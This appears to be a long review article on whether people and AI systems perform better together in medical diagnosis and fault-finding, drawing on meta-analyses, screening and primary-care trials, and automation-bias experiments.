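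Gupta also warns against AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. A health ministry that compares its program with no care at all will always find that the program is better, and may stop trying to hire anyone. It would be fairer to compare the program with whatever else the same money could buy, such as a nurse who visits twice a week.

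## Do people and machines diagnose better together?

A hospital can use a doctor and a program together by showing the doctor the program's answer and letting her make the decision. The pair will make fewer mistakes than the program alone if she corrects its errors more often than she overrules its correct answers.

### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a program is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The doctor catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, but she also wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct answers. The mistakes that remain are the errors she doesn't catch and the correct answers she changes:

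team error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

She helps only if this is lower than *e*, the program's error rate without her. In other words, she has to correct more answers than she spoils, so *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

*e* > *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*)

If a doctor reviewing a program's diagnoses catches 80% of its errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, the break-even point is a program error rate of 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. Her review reduces errors if the program is wrong more often than that and adds errors if it is wrong less often.

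| Program's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the doctor corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 38 |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| 24 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 22 |

The simple argument for human checks, in which a checker cuts a 5% error rate to 1%, depends on her never overruling a correct answer. If she overrules 2% of correct answers, the rate falls only to 2.9%.

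The doctor is equally careful in every row of the table. In the last row, she has only 10 errors to find and 990 correct answers she might wrongly overrule. If she overruled the program only when she was very sure, *f* would fall, but she would probably miss more of its errors too. A better program may also make subtler errors. If she catches only 40% of them, the break-even point rises to 4.8%.

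Complementarity requires the doctor and the program together to make fewer errors than either makes alone. If the doctor would be wrong in 2.5% of cases without the program, a team that is wrong in 2.9% is worse than having no program, even if the team makes fewer errors than the program alone.

### What 106 experiments found

Experiments that plant wrong advice can measure *c* directly, but most researchers only compare final scores. For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that had scored people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These described 106 experiments, many of which tested several arrangements, which gave 370 results to pool.

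The experiments used different scoring systems, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive *g* means the team did better than whatever it was compared with.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
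| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the two did together. Teams did worse in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as when a radiologist decides whether to recall a woman. They gained in creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Most diagnosis in these experiments would count as a decision task.

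Results differ more by whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that may explain why. Participants used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

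The participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% accuracy on the birds. On the hotel reviews, they must have overruled more than 5% of its correct answers, and considerably more if they also corrected many of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

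This fits Green's complaint about agencies that buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it. The staff would still do better with the algorithm than without it, and in these experiments people gained most from AI when it performed better than they did alone (*g* = 0.74).

The results varied widely around these averages. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error, so a hospital can't assume that its own team would lose a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison with the better partner is also slightly biased against teams. If a doctor and a program are equally good, luck will put one of them ahead in a small experiment, and the team then has to beat the lucky score. But the 0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies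 in which AI helps people.

### What the referees objected to

The first version of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper pooled only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee thought this evidence too narrow to support a general claim, and a second advised cutting the new experiments. The revised version dropped the experiments and pooled roughly three times as many papers.

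A third referee objected to the use of average performance, arguing that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors, and that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. A human reviewer who prevents those errors could be worth having even if she lowers average performance.

A small change to the formula shows how much this could matter. If each error that the reviewer catches is *w* times as harmful as each one she introduces, she reduces harm whenever

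*e* > *f* ÷ (*f* + *cw*)

With *w* at 10 and the same doctor as before, the break-even point drops from 2.4% to about 0.25%. If the program is wrong in 1% of cases, she still raises the number of errors per 1,000 cases from 10 to 22, but only two of the 22 are serious, so total harm falls by about 60%.

This works only if she catches serious errors as reliably as the formula assumes. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended scores that give more weight to more serious errors. But they couldn't apply such scores to past experiments, which had mostly measured overall accuracy, so their results neither support nor refute the referee's defence of supervision.

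The researchers had used the term "weak synergy" for cases where a strong AI helps a weak human perform better. The referee who had advised cutting the experiments later questioned whether this was synergy, since people also do better with Google or Photoshop, and the researchers renamed it "augmentation".

### Newer machines

Most of the systems in the review are old by AI standards. Vaccaro and colleagues collected their studies in July 2023, when few researchers had published experiments with chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, points out that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. This could have been the start of an improvement.

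The same team's update on generative AI makes that look less likely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, a somewhat larger loss than in the first review. The estimate of the loss rests on only the 171 of their 1,955 results that include a score for the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

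A different criticism is that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn to work with the programs. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers from the first review and attributes the weak results to designs that paid too little attention to human learning. A radiologist who works with one program for a year may discover that it often misreads a certain kind of scar, but a volunteer with an hour and no feedback can't. Long use could also make the radiologist less attentive, so the experiments may underestimate her skill and overestimate her vigilance.

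### Clinicians with AI

Results from studies of hotel reviews and birds may not apply to hospitals. In the Hindustan Times, Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* attributes an analysis of 52 healthcare studies to Liu and colleagues (not the group that surveyed people about self-driving cars) and reports that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

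These results fit the general pattern. A seven-point gain helps patients whose clinician would otherwise work without the program, but a hospital that could legally and safely use the program alone might do even better.

Most of this research also looks only at the diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits for teams. But researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. Two large randomized trials, in Sweden and Kenya, did track what happened to patients.

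### The Swedish breast-screening trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial that Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet*, enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas while they read.

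The program thus combined deferral with decision support, but a person still looked at every scan. If the score was low, one person looked at it instead of two.

The table shows the sensitivity and interval-cancer figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) alongside the detection rates that an expert panel gives in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

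| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, without a significant rise in false alarms, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That is close to the maximum reduction possible under this rule, which is 50% if every scan is read once instead of twice.

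The higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). It held across age groups and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers, though not for cancers that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. The fall in interval cancers is much less certain. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening would not increase them by more than 20%. They succeeded narrowly, as the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12% reduction as an achievement, although a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41).

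Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which appear afterwards. In the AI-supported group, the rates per 1,000 women were 6.4 and 1.55, so sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Finding more cancers at screening can therefore raise sensitivity a good deal even when interval cancers hardly change, as seems to have happened here. The program helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000.

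Without the program, radiologists might have found some of the other 1.2 cancers at the next screening, when they would have been larger. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led only to needless treatment. The European panel favours the first, more hopeful explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but a cancer that was never going to be dangerous could look like that too. The next round of screening would provide better evidence. If the program mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI-supported group.

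The trial never used the program alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and the program together do better than the program by itself. There is some evidence that radiologists were still needed for mammograms with low scores. In a later study of past mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A service that let it clear every mammogram scoring below 10 would have missed roughly one in eight of those cancers. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a service using it the same way would have missed about half as many.

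The program also gave a score of 10 to about 45% of the scans from women who later had an interval cancer. It was flagging some women whom human readers had cleared, which helps explain how it could be useful even to two radiologists.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing an AI program's result. If the program's score was high enough, the scan went to a panel even if both radiologists had passed it. This did better than conventional reading, but it keeps both human readers, so it offers less relief to a service short of radiologists.

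Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who commented on MASAI for Science Media Centre Spain, praised the trial but noted that it tested one program on one type of mammography machine in one country. The radiologists in the trial had moderate to high experience. Less experienced radiologists might gain more from the program, or they might be worse at dismissing its false alarms.

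### Language models and doctors

A language model can suggest a diagnosis for almost any written case, and a doctor can argue with it, whereas a screening program answers one narrow question. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, a language model working alone diagnosed better than doctors who could consult it.

By the formula, the doctors seem to have spoiled more answers than they corrected, though they may not have seen all the model's answers. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects may never see the diagnosis it would have offered if she had given it the whole case. Goh's result therefore doesn't prove that doctors ignored good advice. It does support Sánchez's warning in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make the clinicians who use it reason more accurately.

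Language models have improved a lot since, but later trials have not clearly shown that clinicians and models do better together. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians who worked with these models. In trials that also tested the model alone, the pair didn't always do better than the model. Documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. In the three studies that measured time, using the model saved none on average. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

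Some doctors now question whether a physician's supervision makes a model safer. An August 2026 article in *JAMA* argues that supervision may sometimes lower accuracy, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The summary also reports that people were averse to algorithms in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice, and that highly expert people were the most averse. The article relies partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' 106 experiments, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

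Expertise could therefore help or hurt. A specialist can catch errors that a junior doctor would miss, which raises *c*, but she may also be quicker to dismiss a correct answer that surprises her, which raises *f*. Her job title alone isn't enough to tell whether she helps, because that depends on which effect is larger.

Another option is to combine diagnoses that people and models make independently. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of AI models outperformed 85% of human diagnosticians on average, but groups that mixed several people with several models were the most reliable. When the models failed, a person often knew the right diagnosis. Adding even one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the results substantially.

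A simple vote shows why it helps when doctors and models make different errors. Suppose two doctors and a model are each right 80% of the time, and the group gives the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the group is right in about 90% of cases. If they all fail on the same cases, it is right in only 80%, no matter how many members it has.

The researchers used written cases rather than patients. A hospital would also need several doctors for each diagnosis, which it might manage for a difficult cancer but not for a sore throat.

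### The Kenyan trial

In most primary care, one person sees the patient and nobody checks her decision. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, that person is usually a clinical officer, who sees patients on her own much as a nurse practitioner does. The clinics tried AI Consult, which uses a language model to review the officer's notes and her diagnosis as she types them into the patient's record.

The team-error formula still applies if the roles are reversed. Here *e* is the officer's error rate, *c* is the share of her errors that she corrects because of the tool, and *f* is the share of her correct decisions that she changes to wrong ones because of it. If she is wrong in 20% of visits, and the tool leads her to correct one error in five but also to change 1% of her correct decisions to wrong ones, her error rate falls to 16.8%. Even this rather weak tool is useful, because a busy officer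 makes many errors that it can help her correct.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, reported gains of about this size. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. All the surveyed clinicians who had the tool said it improved their care. The researchers thought the results depended on the clinics' efforts to fit the tool into the officers' routine and encourage them to use it.

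The 2026 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients were better off with the tool. Researchers randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Between April and July 2025, these officers saw 9,691 participating patients. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others, according to ReachMD, a medical news site, but the difference is not statistically significant. The clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better records, and ReachMD reports lower antibiotic-related costs. Alastair Denniston of the University of Birmingham, whose experts helped run the trial, says in the university's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that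 AI can fit into clinical work safely without undermining patients' trust.

The result may have been disappointing partly because treatment rarely failed in either group. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 failures. Chance could then hide a real reduction of about 0.4 percentage points, or an increase of about 0.8. A tool that prevented 16% of failures would lower the rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%, which this trial could easily have missed. The true uncertainty is greater, because outcomes for patients who saw the same officer are not independent.

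Fourteen days is also a short time to see the effects of a missed diagnosis. Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day, but credits the tool with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The child started medication and may need surgery. If Njeri had sent the infant home, the child could easily have seemed fine two weeks later. Many patients with minor infections, meanwhile, get better regardless of what the officer writes down.

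Given the trial's results, a health ministry can't yet claim that the tool helps more patients recover, even if it reduces diagnostic errors. But the trial doesn't show that better diagnoses are useless.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The answer depends partly on what researchers count as success. MASAI and the earlier Kenyan study compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't. Goh and colleagues also tested whether clinicians with AI did better than the model alone, which is a harder standard to meet.

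The way people and machines divide the work also seems to matter. In most of the decision tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI gave a complete answer and the person chose between that answer and their own. Someone less accurate than the AI then has many chances to choose wrongly. In MASAI, the program's score determined how many radiologists read each scan, and the radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. If the program wrongly gave a scan a low score, a radiologist could still find the cancer.

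Only three of the 106 experiments in the first review assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did slightly better than the better partner alone, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance. In their update, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and this time the difference was statistically significant. They still treat this as a finding to test in new experiments, because researchers who divide the work may also choose more suitable tasks or recruit more skilled people.

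The evidence on when clinicians should see an AI's output is harder to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' 52 clinical studies, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other. But Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found an advantage in waiting to use the AI. They asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Those who marked a recording alone and then used an AI to check their work counted awakenings more accurately than those who had its help from the start. Most of the specialists still preferred help from the start, which was faster.

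These findings may be compatible. A specialist who checks her own marks against the AI's has both assessments in front of her, unlike one who receives a finished case from somebody else. The sleep study is very small, though, and the AI beat the unaided specialists on the same clinical standard the researchers used to train it. Anyone who moves closer to the AI's marks on such a test will score better, even where the AI has learned the standard's mistakes.

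A team can also let the machine make the final judgement with a person's help. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, James Ruffle and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists and AI agents each did better with the other's help. Giving the machine the final judgement might suit a task where it is stronger overall but the radiologist can see something it tends to miss. She could contribute what she knows without being able to overrule its correct answers, but the hospital would have to accept a diagnosis that no doctor had made.

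## Do people and machines troubleshoot better together?

A person and a machine might do better together at finding faults in equipment than at diagnosing patients, because a failed repair quickly reveals a wrong diagnosis. A mechanic who suspects a dead battery can fit a new one and see whether the car starts. If it doesn't, she knows within minutes that the battery wasn't the whole problem, even if a machine suggested it and she believed it. A doctor can learn from a treatment in the same way, but only slowly and unreliably, since many patients recover whatever the doctor does.

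The chance to try a repair also affects how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an aid names the wrong cause in a share *e* of cases, and a wrong repair wastes *r* minutes. A check that takes *v* minutes and catches a share *c* of the wrong diagnoses saves time only if

*v* < *e* × *c* × *r*

If the aid is wrong 10% of the time and a wrong repair wastes 20 minutes, even a perfect check saves only two minutes on average. A mechanic who skips a ten-minute check and tries the repair therefore saves time on average, even though she may look complacent.

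This stops being true when a repair is expensive or impossible to undo. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) gives the example of a chip company sending a finished design to the factory, a step that cannot be reversed. Correcting a mistake afterwards can cost $5 million to $7 million and take up to two months. If an aid is wrong about the cause of a chip's fault 10% of the time and a wrong redesign costs $6 million, a check that catches every wrong diagnosis is worth up to $600,000.

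Pilots can't safely troubleshoot by experimenting. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study of pilots whose aid told them whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. Correct advice improved their decisions, but when the advice was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

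Repairs to faults that come and go are hard to test because a machine may run well for a while even if the repair did nothing. Suppose a machine fails at random, once every two days on average. After a useless repair, it still has a 61% chance of running for a day without trouble. By the rule of three, the mechanic needs about six days without a failure before she can be reasonably confident that the repair worked. Some repairs also hide a fault without removing it. Restarting a computer may clear an error for a week, and whoever suggested the restart will seem to have been right.

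### A simulated life-support system

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system to study fault-finding. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range automatically. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, a red alarm comes on. The operator has to identify which of nine faults has occurred and order the matching repair, which takes 60 seconds. The alarm turns green if the repair is right; otherwise it stays red, and the operator has to control the system by hand until a correct repair is complete.

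An automated aid names the fault. The operator can check most of its diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. For the hardest faults, the operator must also adjust the system and watch how it responds.

In the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The other three worked by hand for a 40-minute block, then with an aid for three blocks, then by hand again. The experimenters told these three groups that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got the next one wrong.

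| What the aid did | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Average time to order the right repair | Average time oxygen was out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 6 of 14 | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Also listed what to do | 7 of 14 | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Also did it, once the student agreed | 5 of 14 | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds |

For faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, the most automated aid was the fastest. It wasn't significantly more or less likely than the others to mislead people. Across all the aids, 18 of the 42 students (43%) ordered the wrong repair for a fault that 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed correctly.

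The aided students still made fewer mistakes over the whole period than either the aid alone or the unaided students, a result called complementarity. The aid alone would have made one mistake in 19 faults. The unaided students got about 91% of the ordinary faults right, so they made about 1.7 mistakes each. The aided students got almost all the ordinary faults right and made an average of 0.43 mistakes on the last one.

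This is a better result than most teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' review achieved. The students caught 57% of the aid's errors and wrongly overruled almost none of its correct diagnoses. If they had overruled more than about 3% of the correct ones, they would have done no better than the aid alone. They probably avoided this because a student who doubted a correct diagnosis could check the relevant readings and see that it was right, whereas someone judging whether a hotel review is fake has nothing to look up.

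The readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, yet 11 of the 18 students who followed it had opened every reading they needed to check it. Those 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

A second experiment tested this with 88 students and the most automated aid. This time 11 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

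By the earlier formula, if these students cared only about time, they had little reason to check the aid. In the first experiment, it was wrong once in 19 faults and a wrong repair wasted 60 seconds, so a perfect check was worth about three seconds per fault. In a real capsule, a minute without proper control of the oxygen might matter far more. But the students who checked and missed the error spent time on checking and still ordered the wrong repair.

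The participants were students rather than control-room staff, and they had other tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts become complacent too, and competing tasks like these cause complacency.

When the students in the first experiment went back to working by hand, all three aided groups could still diagnose faults. Those whose aid had only named the fault or listed the steps had become better at keeping the oxygen in range, but those whose aid had done everything had become slightly worse. The effect was weak after only two hours with the aid, but it hints at how people cope after a failed repair, since an operator who has ordered the wrong repair must keep the oxygen in range while looking for the right one. Manzey and colleagues don't report how long the misled students took to recover.

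### Students, circuits and chatbots

Hu and Ash studied a less controlled kind of teamwork. In a 2025 laboratory exam, third-year engineering students at Oklahoma State University each had 30 minutes to find the fault in a circuit. They had to write down the symptoms, the cause and some possible repairs, and to get full marks they had to demonstrate a working repair. Students could use a language model if they shared the conversation afterwards. Hu and Ash analysed 17 of these conversations, from two semesters of one course that enrolled about 100 students in total.

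The models were good at suggesting causes. This could help, because people tend to think of only a few causes for a fault. Hu and Ash cite research in which programmers found bugs more often and more efficiently when they started with a list of possible causes. Such a list can be useful even if most of it is wrong, as long as each entry is quick to test.

One student uploaded photographs of an amplifier that wasn't working, and ChatGPT suggested four possible causes. The fourth, that the transistor lacked the resistors that set its operating voltage, was correct. But the student then asked about the transistor's connections. ChatGPT replied that one looked right, and he kept suspecting the wiring until he ran out of time. If each cause had taken five minutes to test, he could have checked all four in 20 minutes.

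The models were much worse at reading photographs. Students sent pictures of the circuit itself in seven of the 17 conversations, and almost all of the models' factual errors came after they received images. In one case, ChatGPT took four and a half minutes, about 15% of the examination, to analyse a photograph, then reported that a clip was attached to the wrong power rail. The clip was on the correct rail, but the camera's angle made it appear to be on the wrong one.

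Another student's circuit board worked correctly, but the oscilloscope used to measure its signal had the wrong settings. After receiving a photograph, ChatGPT wrote that it was "99% confident" that the wires were connected to the wrong pins, which was false. After a second photograph, it made three more false claims about the board.

Only the student could check which pins the wires touched, take a measurement or try a repair. That put students in a good position to catch the model's mistakes, but some lacked the knowledge to do so. One was close to discovering that a probe was on the wrong setting, but confused that setting with a different control on the oscilloscope and asked Google's Gemini whether the arrangement was right. When a test fails, a student like this may just ask the chatbot another question.

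The 17 students chose to use a model, and Hu and Ash had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the models helped them find faults more often or sooner. Newer models may also read photographs better than the ones the students used. The conversations are more useful as evidence of how people and models divide the work, with the model proposing causes and the person testing them.

### Faults in software

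Software is often easier to test than a circuit. If a website fails an hour after an update, engineers can restore the previous version and see whether the errors stop. But customers can't use the site while the engineers investigate the wrong cause.

None of these experiments compared how working engineers trace real software or network failures with and without a language model, so they can't show how often a model would name the right cause, how much repair time it would save or how much harm its wrong leads would do. A company could measure this by giving its engineers a model for a random half of incidents. It would have to record when the service came back, how long engineers spent on wrong leads and whether the same fault returned, because a quick restart that left the fault in place could otherwise count as a success.

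Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how language models use advice from other software. They asked the models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code and gave them notes like those an automatic code checker produces, some of which were false. False assurances that the code contained a safety check reduced the share of real flaws the models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that the check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, and often improved it, because the models looked for the check and found it.

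The models could have checked both kinds of note against the code, but they usually checked only the ones that reported a fault. A person might easily do the same. An engineer who reads that a cable is broken will go and look at it, but if she reads that all the cables are fine, she will probably look somewhere else. If that note is wrong, she may try several other repairs before she comes back to the cables.

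Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. When Liu and Gao had each note checked in a separate step and then showed the model which ones were false, one model's accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### What people learn when the advice fails

In the first Berlin experiment, 43% of the aided students ordered the wrong repair even though they could test repairs. They knew the alarm would stay red if the aid was wrong, but until then it had turned green every time. Seeing the aid fail may change people's behaviour more than being able to test a repair does.

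In the second experiment, half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. When the aid was wrong again at the end, only 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The students who saw the early failure took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid, and even then they checked more thoroughly than the others. According to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of this experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, so those who accepted it never saw the repair fail. The experiment therefore can't show how quickly they would have corrected themselves.

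People can also learn a narrow lesson from a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same kind of simulation with 23 engineering students. During training, about half worked with an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. The others only heard that the aid might fail. In the test, the aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

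| | Had seen missed alarms in training | Had only heard that the aid might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first silent fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second silent fault | 18% | 22% |

The second group improved sharply after a single silent fault, which is consistent with the idea that people become more careful after failures they notice. But when the aid named the wrong cause shortly afterwards, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The second group had learned to watch for missed alarms but had not become more suspicious of the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students were exposed to wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

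The experiments had so few students that the exact percentages could easily be wrong, but they suggest that being able to test an answer does little to stop people from accepting bad advice the first time. It helps more afterwards, if the failure is obvious and the next mistake is of the same kind. An operator who has repaired the wrong valve on the aid's advice will probably check its next diagnosis carefully. But she may still trust the aid when it raises no alarm, and then she has no repair to try that could reveal its mistake.

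## How often do people follow wrong advice?

Researchers usually measure how often people follow wrong advice by giving participants a series of cases, each with a recommendation, and making some of the recommendations wrong on purpose. They then compare the participants' answers with those of people who judge the same cases without advice.

Experiments need a group that gets no advice to measure how much harm wrong advice does. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right alone, 90% when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points. A researcher who compared only right advice with wrong advice would find a gap of 50 points, because that gap includes the 20 points that right advice added. Some of the most striking results come from experiments that make only this comparison.

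### Radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms but wrong for 12 of the other 40. The last column of the table gives the number of errors that the percentages imply for those 40.

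| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 errors in grading the mammograms. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and not by much. The others did worse because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and disagreed with about a fifth of the correct ones.

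Dratsch and colleagues report no unaided readings, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is harm from wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* does include unaided readings, with nine readers judging 20 brain scans both with and without an AI's marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% without the AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

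Experienced people seem less likely to follow wrong advice, at least in radiology. But *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that junior readers may also gain most from correct advice. Keeping the AI away from trainees would protect them from its mistakes, but a hospital that did so might lose much of the AI's benefit.

### Physicians with a chatbot

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

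*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice included errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The physicians also named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Since the advice differed in only three of the six cases, the overall gap of 14.4 percentage points implies a gap of about 29 points on those three. The physicians given flawed advice would have been right on about 62% of them, much more often than the radiologists. They could look things up elsewhere, and some may never have seen the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according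 to NEJM Clinician.

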